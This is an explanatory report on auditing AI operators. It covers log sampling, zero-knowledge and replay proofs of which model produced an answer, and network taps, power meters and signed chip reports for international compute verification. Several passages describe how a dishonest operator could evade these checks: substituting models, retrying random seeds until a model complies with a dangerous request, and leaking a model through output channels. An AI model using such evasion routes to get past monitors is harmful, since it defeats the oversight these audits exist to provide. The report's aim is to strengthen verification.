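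OpenAI's search proposal had the same difficulty. The search would have divided the 20 million conversations into hits, which the publishers would read, and a remainder, which they would know only through classifier labels. If the publishers had opened 3,000 conversations from the remainder and found nothing relevant, the search could still have missed 20,000 relevant conversations, many times more than they expected in the entire sample. To be confident that it had missed no more than about 20, they would have needed to open 3 million. The judges gave other reasons for ordering full production, but the arithmetic supports the publishers' position on this point.

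To make labels more trustworthy, the operator should include the label in each committed entry and anchor the size of each group, so that it cannot move entries between groups after the draw. The auditor can also run its own classifier over the whole log on the operator's premises and take out only the positions of suspicious entries, but someone then has to check that the classifier received the committed data.

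Grouping by date is safer, because an operator that anchors its log every hour cannot later move an entry to another month. Dates can be important, as with the 88 million extra logs that Wang ordered OpenAI to produce, which predate the company's filter to block the reproduction of books and articles. An average over the whole period would have mixed results from before and after the filter was introduced.

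An auditor can also group requests by recorded outcome. In the earlier example of a refusal log, the operator had relabelled 2,000 generated images as denials, so one in twenty of the 40,000 denials recorded among a million requests was false. A random sample of 59 denials would have a 95 percent chance of including a false one, while a sample from the whole log would need about 1,500 requests for the same chance. But a false denial would look like any other when the operator opened it. To identify it, the auditor would have to ask the 59 users what they had received. The operator might resist this on privacy grounds, and some of the users would have reasons to lie.

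### A single grave answer

Random sampling can measure how often a common behavior occurs, but it is nearly useless for finding an isolated event. If a log holds 100 billion conversations and in one of them a chat service gave someone working instructions for a nerve agent, a random sample of 20 million has a 1 in 5,000 chance of including that conversation. For a 95 percent chance, the auditor would have to open 95 billion. That one answer could do more harm than a million copied newspaper paragraphs, but a random sample is no more likely to include it than any other entry.

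For cases like this, auditors need a lead, such as a user's complaint, an employee's report or evidence from a police investigation. Even a rough date helps, because 100 billion conversations spread evenly over two years come to about 5.7 million an hour, which software can search. The commitment is useful here because the operator cannot rewrite the records from that hour after it learns what the auditor is looking for.

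A random sample of a log cannot include conversations that were never logged. It also leaves out whole categories outside the agreed boundary, such as the temporary and Enterprise chats missing from the ChatGPT sample. An auditor should name those categories when reporting a rate.

An auditor with an independent record of conversations can draw the sample from that record instead of from the log. If volunteers have kept receipts for a million conversations, checking 3,000 of them at random against the log would probably expose an operator that had left out one in a thousand of those conversations.

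## Checking hidden content and hidden models by proof

An auditor who opens a random sample of a log has to read users' conversations. With zero-knowledge proofs, the operator can answer some of the auditor's questions by proving that a statement about the committed data is true while keeping the data hidden. The same method can show which model produced an answer without revealing the model's weights. The computation needed for these proofs fell sharply in 2026, and it is now practical for an operator to produce them for a sample of its requests, though not for all of them.

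### A refusal as a statement to prove

Suppose the chat service screens every prompt with a classifier called C, a small model that gives each prompt a risk score between 0 and 1. The service is supposed to refuse anything above 0.8. The operator has published a commitment to C's weights, the numbers that determine how C behaves, and its log holds salted commitments to each prompt and decision. For entry 600, the auditor asks for a proof of this statement:

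*The committed prompt, run through committed classifier C, scored above the threshold, and the recorded decision was a refusal.*

The auditor knows the threshold and the three commitments. Only the operator knows the prompt, the weights and the salts. The statement is true if the operator's secret values meet four conditions:

1. The prompt and its salt hash to the prompt commitment in entry 600.
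2. The weights match the published commitment to C.
3. Those weights, applied to that prompt, give a score above 0.8.
4. The word "refuse" and its salt hash to the decision commitment in entry 600.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) lists the properties that such a proof needs. An honest operator must always be able to convince the auditor, and no operator must be able to do so without holding values that meet the conditions. The auditor must learn nothing except that such values exist. Here the auditor still learns that the prompt scored above 0.8 and that the log records a refusal, because the statement being proved contains both facts.

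### Checking a sum without redoing it

Condition 3 takes the most work to prove, because even a small model performs millions of multiplications. Nearly all of them belong to long sums of products. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes sumcheck, the usual way to prove such sums. A toy example with two weights shows how it works.

Suppose C multiplies the weights 3 and 5 by the values 2 and 4, which it has computed from the prompt, and adds the results: 3 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 26. The operator draws a straight line through each pair of numbers. The line w(x) = 3 + 2x gives the two weights at x = 0 and x = 1, and a(x) = 2 + 2x gives the two values. Multiplying the lines gives

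g(x) = (3 + 2x)(2 + 2x) = 6 + 10x + 4x²

The proof then has three steps:

1. The operator claims a total of 26 and sends the formula for g. The auditor checks that g(0) + g(1) = 6 + 20 = 26.
2. The auditor picks a random number, say 7, and calculates g(7) = 272.
3. The operator opens its commitments to the two lines at x = 7, which gives 17 and 16. The auditor checks that 17 × 16 = 272.

To claim a total of 30, the operator would have to send a different formula, such as 6 + 10x + 8x². That formula passes the first check, but at x = 7 it gives 468, while the committed lines still give 272. Two different formulas of this type agree for at most two values of x, and the auditor chooses x from an enormous range. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) built a proof system for language models in which that range has about 2^124 values. A longer sum takes more rounds, but each round halves the number of terms,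 so a billion terms need only 30 rounds.

A plain hash of a formula doesn't let the operator prove the formula's value at a single point, such as x = 7, so these systems use polynomial commitments, which do. For steps that are not sums, such as exponentials, the operator proves that each input-output pair appears in an agreed table.

The toy version is not zero-knowledge, because the numbers 17 and 16 reveal something about the weights and the prompt. A zero-knowledge system masks such values with random ones. Solberg's system lacks this masking, and Solberg estimates that a secret model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs.

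The operator can also produce a proof without a live exchange. It hashes everything it has sent so far and uses the result in place of the auditor's random number, so the proof is a file that anyone can check later. As with the seed for a random sample, the operator could keep retrying until it got a number that let a false proof pass, but Solberg puts the chance of success at about 2^-103 per round, including the effect of a puzzle that slows each attempt.

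### What a valid proof leaves open

Even a perfect proof of the statement about entry 600 leaves several questions unanswered:

- **Is C a good classifier?** If C gave every prompt a score of 0.99, the operator could prove the statement for every refusal in the log. C could also miss every request about nerve agents that avoids a few obvious words.
- **Did the operator log every prompt?** A request that never entered the log has no commitment, so the auditor has nothing to ask about.
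- **Did the refusal reach the user?** Condition 4 concerns the record of a decision. The server could have recorded "refuse" and sent the answer anyway.
- **Did C run when the request arrived?** The operator can compute the proof months later. It might have decided by some other method, or by none, and found afterwards that C agreed.

Proofs about refusals alone also cannot reveal prompts that scored above 0.8 and received answers. A better statement to prove is that the recorded decision was a refusal if the score was above 0.8, and permission otherwise. As with openings, the auditor should choose the entries. If the operator proved this statement for 3,000 entries drawn at random, the auditor would have good evidence, without reading any prompts, that the recorded decisions follow the operator's stated rule.

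### What full proofs cost now

The time needed to produce a proof depends mainly on the size of the model. Xia and colleagues report that the 2024 system zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens, the words and word fragments that language models read and write.

Two systems published in November 2026, FlashProve and Solberg's Sable, are much faster. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which is meant to expose, for example, a routing service that secretly substitutes a cheaper model. Pogorelec (2026) reports FlashProve's resource requirements in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

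| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters (about 17 billion active per token) | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
| Cost compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of one proof | 18.8 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check it | 21 seconds on one processor thread | 19 seconds on one processor core |
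| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The overhead multiples have different baselines, so they don't show which system is more efficient. The proofs also cover different things. According to Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, a FlashProve proof by default checks only one token, the most likely next token after the given text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply by a looser standard. FlashProve does not check random sampling, the step in which a model picks among several likely tokens. It also accepts a reply that the operator has cut short, so an operator could remove a safety warning from the end of an answer and still pass the check. A Sable proof covers every token, the random choices and the point where the reply stopped.

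FlashProve's mathematics has stronger support because the team proved the protocol's main properties in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. But Pogorelec notes that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code describe the same system, so someone has to compare them by hand.

Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents, at public prices for computing time. Proofs for 3,000 such requests would cost about $190. An operator that handled a billion of them a day would pay $64 million a day to prove them all. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one high-end graphics processor, so 3,000 requests of 1,024 tokens would take it about eight hours. Auditing a sample of requests is therefore already affordable, at least for models of this size.

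The operator also has to accept a change to its model, because both systems replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole numbers and the proof applies to that version. In Solberg's tests, the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely token as the original at 86.3 percent of positions. The difference matters less for finished answers, since whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics. But if the operator serves the original model and proves the whole-number version, the proof may be for an answer that no user received.

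### Why two honest runs give different answers

Language models normally use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest, so the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each addition rounds down to 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101.

Graphics processors add thousands of numbers in an order that can vary with the software and with how many requests they handle together, and rounding makes the total depend slightly on that order. If two tokens have almost equal scores, this tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and every later token may then change. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that this happens even when the model always picks the most likely token and runs on the user's own hardware.

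An auditor who reruns a request therefore has to accept small differences instead of requiring the hashes to match. A dishonest operator can use that tolerance to hide small savings, such as running the model at lower numerical precision than advertised.

*DiFR* (2025) uses a statistical test to check the operator's account of how an answer was produced. The operator states the model, numerical precision, sampling settings and random seed. The auditor reruns the model on the prompt and the operator's answer under the same settings, measures the difference and decides whether rounding alone could explain it. Knowing the seed helps because random sampling can otherwise make two honest runs differ. The auditor needs the model's weights, so this test suits open models or a regulator with access to the operator's systems.

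Rerunning a finished answer takes fewer computing resources than generating it, because the auditor already has all the tokens and can process them together. In *VeriLLM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) put the figure at about 1 percent of the original run, and they set their tolerance by measuring differences between real machines. By their formula, that figure applies to an answer 99 times as long as the prompt, so checking a short answer to a long document would save much less.

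Exact replay removes the need for tolerance by fixing every rounding step in advance. Solberg's whole-number model does this, and its random choices depend on a number the user supplies. Anyone who has the weights can rerun a request and get an identical answer, so comparing hashes works again. But the operator must run the specified arithmetic for every user and accept any loss of speed or accuracy. The next section applies replay to a data centre's recorded traffic.

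*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to avoid that sacrifice by proving ordinary floating-point runs, with a separate limit on the rounding error in each operation. In calibration on five models, the limits wrongly rejected none of 1.85 million blocks of matrix multiplications. This shows that honest operators would pass, but not how far a dishonest one could steer an answer by pushing every rounding error to its limit in the same direction. The method is also still slow, taking 450 seconds to produce one proof for a model of only 0.6 billion parameters.

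### IMMACULATE: demanding proof after the answer

Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, combine a tolerance with surprise audits. They assume an operator that cheats to save or make money, by running a smaller model, using lower precision or billing for tokens it never produced. It cheats on at least 10 percent of requests and cannot tell the auditor from other users. An audit has four steps:

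1. Before the service opens, the operator publishes a hash of a reference model, which is the declared model at full precision.
2. With every answer, the operator sends a hash of the scores that the model gave to possible tokens at each step. It keeps the scores themselves for a set period, at a cost of about one kilobyte per token.
3. The auditor sends an ordinary-looking prompt, waits for the answer and the hash, then immediately reveals its identity and demands a proof.
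4. The operator reruns the request on the reference model and proves how far the committed scores were from the reference scores.

In the rerun, the reference model has to follow the tokens of the original answer. Otherwise, one early difference could make the two texts diverge, and the later scores would no longer be comparable.

The main measure of deviation is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Suppose the served model gave "yes" a probability of 0.70 and "no" 0.30, while the reference model gave them 0.62 and 0.38. The distance is half of 0.08 + 0.08, or 0.08. The auditor flags a request if the distance exceeds a chosen threshold for too many of its tokens.

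Guo and colleagues compared honest service at 16-bit precision with service at 8-bit precision and, for two of the models, with a smaller model from the same family.

| Declared model | Tokens over 0.1: honest | Tokens over 0.1: 8-bit | Tokens over 0.1: smaller model | 8-bit requests caught | Smaller-model requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 0.017% | 1.7% | 11% | 5.3–9.7% | 42–99% |
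| Qwen3-32B | 0.17% | 4.8% | 28% | 1.3–3.6% | 96–97% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.074% | 5.5% | not tested | 2.0–5.0% | not tested |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.0066% | 1.6% | not tested | 3.0–10.3% | not tested |

The test therefore exposes a smaller model almost at once, but it usually misses a single request served at lower precision. The auditor compensates by testing many requests. If the operator cheats on a tenth of its requests and the test catches 1 percent of those, each audit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of catching the operator. With 3,000 audits a day and an alarm triggered by four flagged requests, Guo and colleagues calculate at least a 30 percent chance of an alarm each day. The operator then has at most about a 1 in 44,000 chance of avoiding an alarm for a month.

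The test is estimated to wrongly flag fewer than 1 in 100,000 honest requests. This figure comes from a curve fitted to the data, because only a few thousand requests were tested and no honest ones were flagged. This false-flag rate also limits how rare a deviation the audit can find. An operator that used lower precision on only one request in a thousand would trigger about one correct flag per 100,000 audits, which is no more than the permitted rate of false flags.

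The auditor's secrecy may be the hardest condition to maintain. Every audit ends with the auditor revealing itself, so the operator learns which account to treat well in future. To run 3,000 audits a day, the auditor would need a constant supply of new accounts or the help of many ordinary users.

An honest operator has little routine overhead. Recording and hashing the scores reduced the number of requests the system could handle by 0.3 to 1 percent. Each proof took 400 to 900 times as long to produce as the original answer, but the operator has to produce so few that the total time is negligible.

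For this step, the prototype reran the model in an enclave instead of using zero-knowledge proofs. An enclave is a protected area of a processor designed to keep even the computer's owner from interfering, and an auditor who relies on one has to trust the chip's maker. A cryptographic proof would remove that dependence, and the newer systems suggest that it would take no longer. However, those systems prove whole-number models and would need changes to measure distances from a full-precision model.

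The design also lets the server choose its own random seed. Suppose the declared model refuses a certain dangerous request nine times in ten. The operator could run it repeatedly with different seeds and send the first answer that complied, and the audit would confirm that the declared model produced it. Basing the seed on a number from the user, as Solberg's system does, would prevent this. No choice of seed would help if the model complied on the first try, because IMMACULATE checks which model produced an answer, not whether the operator should have sent it.

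### Opening parts of a computation

An auditor can check a small part of each request instead of requiring full proofs for a few. The operator commits to the intermediate values of a computation, the auditor picks some of them at random, and the operator opens those.

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, put the model's intermediate values in a Merkle tree and open random paths from the output back to the input. Their method relies on a statistical observation that models that behave differently also have clearly different intermediate values. They tried several ways of faking the declared model's values, and the method detected all of them. They report that proving takes the operator milliseconds, rather than the minutes needed for full proofs, although the proofs are moderately larger.

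*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) concentrates the checks on the layers of a model that most affect its output. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the operator's extra work took 98.6 milliseconds, or about 1 percent of the time it took to produce the answer, and the auditor's check took 12 milliseconds. The method detected tampering with 96 percent accuracy. The auditor recalculates some of the opened values from the model's weights, so the operator cannot keep the weights secret from the auditor.

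An operator that knew which layers the auditor preferred could cheat in the others. Baser and colleagues therefore make some of the choices at random after the operator has committed. If the auditor selects a dishonest layer with probability p, a share r of that layer's values is wrong, and the auditor checks k of them, the chance of catching the operator is at least

p × (1 − (1 − r)^k)

If p = 1/4, a tenth of the values are wrong and there are 20 checks, the chance is 22 percent for a single audit and about 92 percent for ten separate audits. If only one value in 5,000 is wrong, the chance for a single audit falls to 0.1 percent.

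These designs work well against an operator that regularly runs a cheaper model, since this changes values throughout the computation, but they are weak against a single targeted change. An operator may need to alter only C's final score to turn one refusal into permission, and the auditor would probably never open that value. A full proof covers every step, including that one. An auditor could also require the operator to open or prove the final score every time, and check only the earlier values at random.

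A cryptographic weakness would also affect the two designs differently. Baser and colleagues' commitments use elliptic curves and depend on secret numbers from a one-time setup. If the weaknesses announced in December 2026 extend to those curves, an operator might recover the secret numbers and open a commitment to any value. Anchuri and colleagues' Merkle trees depend only on a hash function, as do the commitments in FlashProve and Sable.

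Anchuri and colleagues also describe a way to settle disagreements between two operators running the same model. If their outputs differ, a referee asks both for their intermediate values halfway through the computation. If these values match, the first difference must be in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first. Repeating this narrows a million steps to one in about 20 rounds, and the referee recalculates only that step. The method identifies the correct output only if at least one operator is honest, and a company with a secret model is unlikely to give a competitor a copy.

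### Passing an audit and failing on new data

A proof that a committed model passed a test can be valid even if the model is bad. Luck and colleagues showed that a model could pass a cryptographic audit with over 99 percent accuracy and then score under 30 percent on fresh examples of the same kind. They also produced misleading passes for fairness and a standard measure of privacy.

The cryptography worked in these audits. The operator proved a true statement about the audit data, but it had known those data before it committed to its model. Luck and colleagues reviewed nine published schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three of those six had no protection. The other three of the six did not fully describe their procedure but suggested using public datasets, which would make them vulnerable.

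The remedy is to fix the order of events:

1. The operator commits to the model.
2. The auditor draws test data that are independent of the model and of its training data.
3. The operator proves how the committed model performs on those data.
4. The auditor does not use the data again, because the operator has now seen them.

An auditor has the same reason to wait for an anchored root before drawing a sample from a log. A test of 20 fresh questions is enough to expose a gross failure, because a model with 30 percent accuracy would get about 14 wrong, while one with 99 percent accuracy would rarely miss more than one. Distinguishing 99 percent accuracy from 98 percent takes well over a thousand questions, and the auditor needs new ones for every audit.

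The proofs for such a test take a practical amount of time. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proving a committed model's performance on inputs that the auditor chooses, took about 131 seconds for a 512-token input to a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, 20 inputs would take about 44 minutes and 1,400 about two days.

After the test, the operator could deploy a different model. To detect this, the auditor would need proofs that later answers came from the committed model, at least for a random sample of requests. Any update to the model also requires a new commitment and a new test, which could burden an operator that adjusts its safety filter every week.

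The chat service's own log could supply fresh data for testing classifier C. If the operator commits to C on 1 June, the auditor can sample prompts that users send in July, which the operator could not have known in June. These would also resemble real use more closely than prompts the auditor invented. The operator could prove C's score for each prompt without revealing any of the prompts. But somebody would still have to read them to decide which ones C should have flagged.

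## Hashing all traffic in and out of a data centre

Random samples and zero-knowledge proofs cover only what the operator chose to record. The strongest remedy for omission is to stop relying on the operator to do the hashing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting devices on every cable between an AI cluster and the outside world to hash all the content that passes through. The auditor receives only the hashes. The operator stores the content and must later produce data that matches any hash the auditor picks.

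Suppose the chat service answers a question about nerve agents and leaves the conversation out of its log. The answer still crosses a cable to reach the user, so the auditor receives a hash of it. If the auditor challenges that hash, the operator must produce the answer or fail the challenge. The design would also catch an operator that sent an image but logged a refusal, because the hash commits the operator to the data it sent.

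Cankaya and colleagues had treaties between rival states in mind. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues that the political feasibility of such treaties can depend on whether each state can check that the others are complying. Data centres are a practical place to check because, as the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out, computing resources are measurable and only a few companies have enough of them. But under a treaty, a government may help the operator cheat, and the auditor may be a rival government that wants to steal the model, so the design has to protect each side from the other.

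### The path of one request

Networks divide data into small blocks called packets, each with a header that contains delivery details. A user's prompt would take this route:

1. The prompt reaches the data centre in encrypted form, and a server near the edge decrypts it.
2. The packets enter the gateway device. It overwrites header details that a sender could have chosen in order to carry a hidden message, and keeps a table so that replies still reach the right user.
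3. A processor in the device hashes the contents of a fixed number of packets together. It leaves out the headers, which operators don't usually keep.
4. The packets continue to the computers that run the model.
5. The answer passes through the device on its way out. The device holds outgoing packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule.
6. The hashes travel to the auditor over a separate optical fibre, and both sides note when they arrive.

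If the operator also encrypts traffic inside the data centre, the device hashes the encrypted packets. The operator then has to store the keys with its records so that the packets can be decrypted in a later audit.

The decrypting server is outside the monitored section. This matters little for a treaty concerned with what leaves the cluster, but it matters for an audit of refusals. If the operator ran its safety filter on that outer server, the gateway would hash the model's raw answers, including those the filter later blocked. The operator could also change an answer there after the gateway hashed it. The auditor would need users' receipts to find out what reached them.

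### How each side watches the other's equipment

The auditor can't rely on a hashing device that the operator controls, and the operator won't let the auditor's device read customers' conversations unless the operator can see everything the device sends out. In Cankaya and colleagues' solution, each side supplies some of the equipment and monitors the other's through optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre so that a second fibre carries a copy. This removes the need for a processor that both sides trust. Cankaya points out in a later working draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, that the simplest splitters are just strands of glass fused together, which both sides can inspect under a microscope.

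The auditor's processor computes the hashes, and a splitter gives the operator a copy of its output. The operator has the same traffic, so it can recompute the hashes and confirm that the processor has sent nothing else. The hashes then pass through the operator's equipment, which controls when they are sent on, so the auditor's processor cannot send information through their timing. A second splitter lets the auditor check that the operator has not altered the hashes.

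The two sides generate the random values for the packet headers together, in the same way as a joint seed for a random sample.

This arrangement is complicated because proving that a chip contains no hidden functions is very hard. Cankaya writes that arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both parties to a nuclear treaty could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The auditor's processor would also be in the operator's building, so the auditor would depend on guards and inspections to stop the operator from replacing it.

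### How much data one hash should cover

Both sides have to agree on how many packets go into each hash. Cankaya and colleagues give an example with 150 packets per hash and one token per packet. If the model writes an answer of 120 tokens and then one of 70, the first hash covers the whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second. The next hash covers the other 40. To meet a challenge to the first hash, the operator needs both prompts, both answers and a record of where in the second answer that hash ended.

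Smaller units produce more hashes to store but require less computation when the auditor challenges a unit. The table shows this trade-off for the paper's example cluster of 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs), each producing 2,000 tokens a second.

| One hash covers | Hashes to store per year | Output to replay for 3,200 challenges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 packet | 200 petabytes | 3,200 tokens |
| 150 packets | 1.3 petabytes | 480,000 tokens |
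| 1 second of the cluster's output | 1 gigabyte | 640 billion tokens |

The last row amounts to 53 minutes of work for the entire cluster. At one hash a month, a single challenge would mean replaying a month of work. The first two rows understate the effort somewhat, because the replay also has to process the prompt and any earlier part of the answer.

Hashing small units also puts users' privacy at risk, because the device adds no salt. If each packet contains one token from a vocabulary of 200,000 and nothing else unpredictable, the auditor can hash every possible packet and match the hashes to recover the answers. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a specialised chip could recover up to about seven tokens of ordinary text in a month. They recommend sending at least ten tokens together or hashing about 100 packets at a time.

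Ten tokens seems too few to prevent guessing, because a language model can often narrow the plausible choices for each token well below the thousand that the calculation assumes. With ten choices per token, ten tokens have ten billion combinations, which the same chip could test in far less than a second. A stock refusal of any length would be easy to recognise from its hash.

Packets usually also contain a timestamp and an identifier that the auditor does not know, and these can serve as a salt. But an operator could hide data in unpredictable values, so a treaty might restrict them.

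The operator has to store far more data than the auditor. Chat services often send each token in about 200 bytes of formatting, and the hash covers all of it. For the example cluster, this comes to 1,260 petabytes a year, or about €22.5 million in hard drives. Cankaya and colleagues put this at under 1 percent of the cost of the data centre and consider the estimate pessimistic. If the operator kept only the tokens, at about three bytes each, and rebuilt the formatting when needed, it would need to store about 19 petabytes a year.

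The operator could save even more space by storing only the prompts and settings and regenerating the answers when challenged. But Cankaya points out in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that an almost perfect copy does not match the original's hash. An honest operator could therefore fail a challenge because of one wrong character in a regenerated answer. Keeping the full text avoids this risk, but it means storing every user's conversations for as long as the agreement requires, even if users want them deleted.

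### Replaying a challenged hash

Cankaya and colleagues leave the replay facility to other work. Cankaya's draft describes one inside the operator's data centre, isolated from all other networks, where a challenge would proceed as follows:

1. The auditor chooses hashes at random and sends them in over a one-way link.
2. The operator supplies the matching content, a statement of what it was (such as an answer to a particular prompt), and the settings needed to repeat the computation.
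3. Three sets of computers separately check the content against the hashes. The operator trusts one set, the auditor another and a third party the last.
4. Each set has the model run again on the same input and compares the result with the recorded answer. The fast hardware that runs the model never receives the recorded answer, so it can't simply copy it.
5. Software checks the content against the agreed rules, such as a list of permitted models.
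6. If all three sets agree, the facility releases a short result. By default, this contains little more than the challenged hashes.

If the operator can't produce content that matches the hash, it fails the challenge outright. If the replay gives a different answer, the operator may have lied about its settings or the work, or there may have been a technical fault. If the three sets of computers disagree, the facility releases nothing and the parties investigate. Cankaya acknowledges that a cheating operator could blame a mismatch on a malfunction, and that treating every malfunction as cheating would soon destroy the agreement. The draft leaves the investigation procedure to negotiation.

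Rounding differences make the fourth step difficult. Cankaya argues that exact replay is possible if the operator records the hardware type, model weights, software versions, division of work among chips and number of requests processed together. A commenter on *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, the LessWrong version of the draft, objects that one unpredictable component anywhere in the software would break exact replay, and that any update could introduce one unnoticed. The objection seems strongest for a treaty covering every training run in a large data centre. A chat service that runs a few models on standard software would have less to control.

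The auditor needs to replay only a random sample of the records. If the operator has misreported one record in a thousand, a random sample of 3,200 has a 96 percent chance of including at least one false record.

If all 3,200 challenges succeed, the auditor has good evidence that the operator has misreported less than 0.1 percent of the hashed records, provided that replay detects every false record. In the example cluster, 0.1 percent is 200,000 tokens a second, or the full output of 100 GPUs. An operator that misreported that much every day would have less than one chance in a billion of passing seven daily audits. However, the audits would almost certainly fail to detect a single dangerous answer that the operator hid.

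### What a successful audit leaves unproved

A successful audit is good evidence that the traffic the operator declared is the traffic that crossed the monitored cables. Three other claims need separate evidence:

- **No undeclared computing took place inside.** The device can detect results only when they leave. An operator could train a forbidden model and keep it in the cluster, or do secret work whose result is a single yes or no. Cankaya and colleagues suggest that, with enough replays, the auditor could conclude that the declared work left no capacity for anything else. But if the declared work accounts for only 70 percent of the cluster's capacity, the other 30 percent remains unexplained.
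- **No other link exists.** The operator might have a hidden cable or radio transmitter, or an employee might carry out a disk. The design assumes that guards, inspections and sensors prevent this. It also can't reveal a second data centre that nobody has declared.
- **The declared work was permitted.** A matching hash shows that the operator has produced the right content. Somebody still has to decide whether the model should have given that answer.

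Outputs that cannot be replayed exactly can also carry hidden data. In the paper's worst case, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak about 40 megabits a second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

### Looking inside the cluster

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists six sources of evidence that states could combine: security features in AI chips, network taps (devices that copy the data on a cable), sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies. The gateway is a kind of network tap. Whistleblower programmes are simpler and could begin sooner, and an employee could reveal a hidden cable or an undeclared data centre. How well these programmes work depends on how many people know of the violation and how loyal those people are.

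Taps between the computers in a cluster could expose work whose results never leave the building, but they would have to handle far more data, because the chips constantly exchange intermediate results. Cankaya therefore expects these taps to capture random samples of the traffic between chips, although they might be able to hash all traffic between the chips and the storage systems.

Optical splitters also don't work on copper cables, which often connect the chips within a rack. Some of Google's groups of linked chips contain more than 9,000 processors. According to Cankaya, an entire training run for a leading model could happen inside one of these groups without sending traffic through a tap between groups.

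Power use gives the auditor less detail. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of the current that a GPU drew while it was idle, training a model or answering requests. A detector that had learned only the permitted patterns, idling and answering requests, flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time segments that contained forbidden training, including training that Kimpson had tried to disguise in five ways. But if an operator secretly trained a model while the auditor was recording the permitted patterns, the detector could later miss hidden training with no sign of a problem.

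*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) points out that, more generally, the meter measures total power, while the operator controls how much computing it gets from that power. The analysis also has to assume that the declared work ran, which a meter can't confirm. Replaying traffic from the gateway would help confirm it, so the two methods complement each other.

An auditor could also require the operator to wipe the cluster's memory, which would destroy any hidden model stored there. The engineering company Amodo tested this on Nvidia H200 processors. Its paper *Memory Wipes* estimates that wiping a newer GB200 system would take about 24 hours, mostly because disks are slow to overwrite. Wiping everything except the disks would take about 43 minutes, by the same estimate, but a model could survive on a disk.

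A different approach is to limit the speed of the connections between chips so that the chips can answer requests but cannot efficiently train a large model together. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which such limits affected training and answering differently. Limiting speed is less intrusive than a tap because nobody has to record the traffic. It would not help an auditor check whether a chat service refuses dangerous requests, since the service could answer them within the speed limit.

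### Chips that sign what they ran

An auditor could obtain signed reports from the chips instead of watching the cables, and some chips can already produce them. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* describes reports that show an Nvidia chip is genuine and has current security updates, and protected areas of a processor that can prove which code they are running.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending this idea by sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can read all the data and instructions going in and out. The second processor could sign a statement that, for example, a model's training used less than a certain amount of computing, without revealing the exact amount. It could also block forbidden work, which a passive tap can't do.

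An auditor can trust a signed report only if the signing key has stayed secret. In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers extracted such keys from the protected areas of commercial processors. An operator that did the same could sign a report of work that never took place, and the auditor could not tell it from a genuine one. Signed reports still help against hackers who have no physical access to the machine, but they offer much weaker protection against an operator, which owns the machine and can work on it in private for months. The chip maker can fix a known weakness in new chips, but the auditor would still have to doubt earlier reports from the affected ones.

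The sealed enclosure is meant to solve this problem by erasing the key when it detects tampering. Petrie and colleagues say it would have to withstand attacks by states, and that early versions might have to compromise on security. Until someone builds and tests such an enclosure, an auditor who relies on signed reports needs guards around the machines, as the gateway does.

### From design to pilot

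Nobody had built or tested the complete gateway when Cankaya and colleagues published their paper. They had run a simulation in Python that handled about 39 megabits a second, while their example cluster would send out about 320,000 megabits a second. They argue that this gap is not a serious obstacle, since other researchers have built devices that clean packet headers at 100,000 megabits a second, and stock exchanges already use fast taps to record trading. They expect a small demonstration to take a few engineers a few months.

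Some of that work has begun. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot that combines network taps with replay on a rack of H200 processors. The pilot uses DiFR, the statistical test that allows for rounding differences, so the replay does not have to be exact. Amodo is also working on packet hashing and tap design.

The parts that would secure a pilot against a determined operator are less advanced. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* summarises a status report by Amodo that rates the secure installation of taps, the security of replay servers and physical audits as "not on track". Researchers had not yet begun trying to defeat the replay. *Fides*, an open-source program, tests some of the hashing and sampling steps, but with simulated records of chip activity instead of real network traffic.

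### Cost, intrusion and who has to agree

| Source of evidence | Estimated cost | What the equipment receives | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway at the edge | About 0.01% of the data centre's cost | All traffic in and out, though only hashes reach the auditor | The operator and the auditor |
| Taps inside the cluster | 0.2–1.5% | Samples of the data that chips exchange | Also equipment makers, where the cables are copper |
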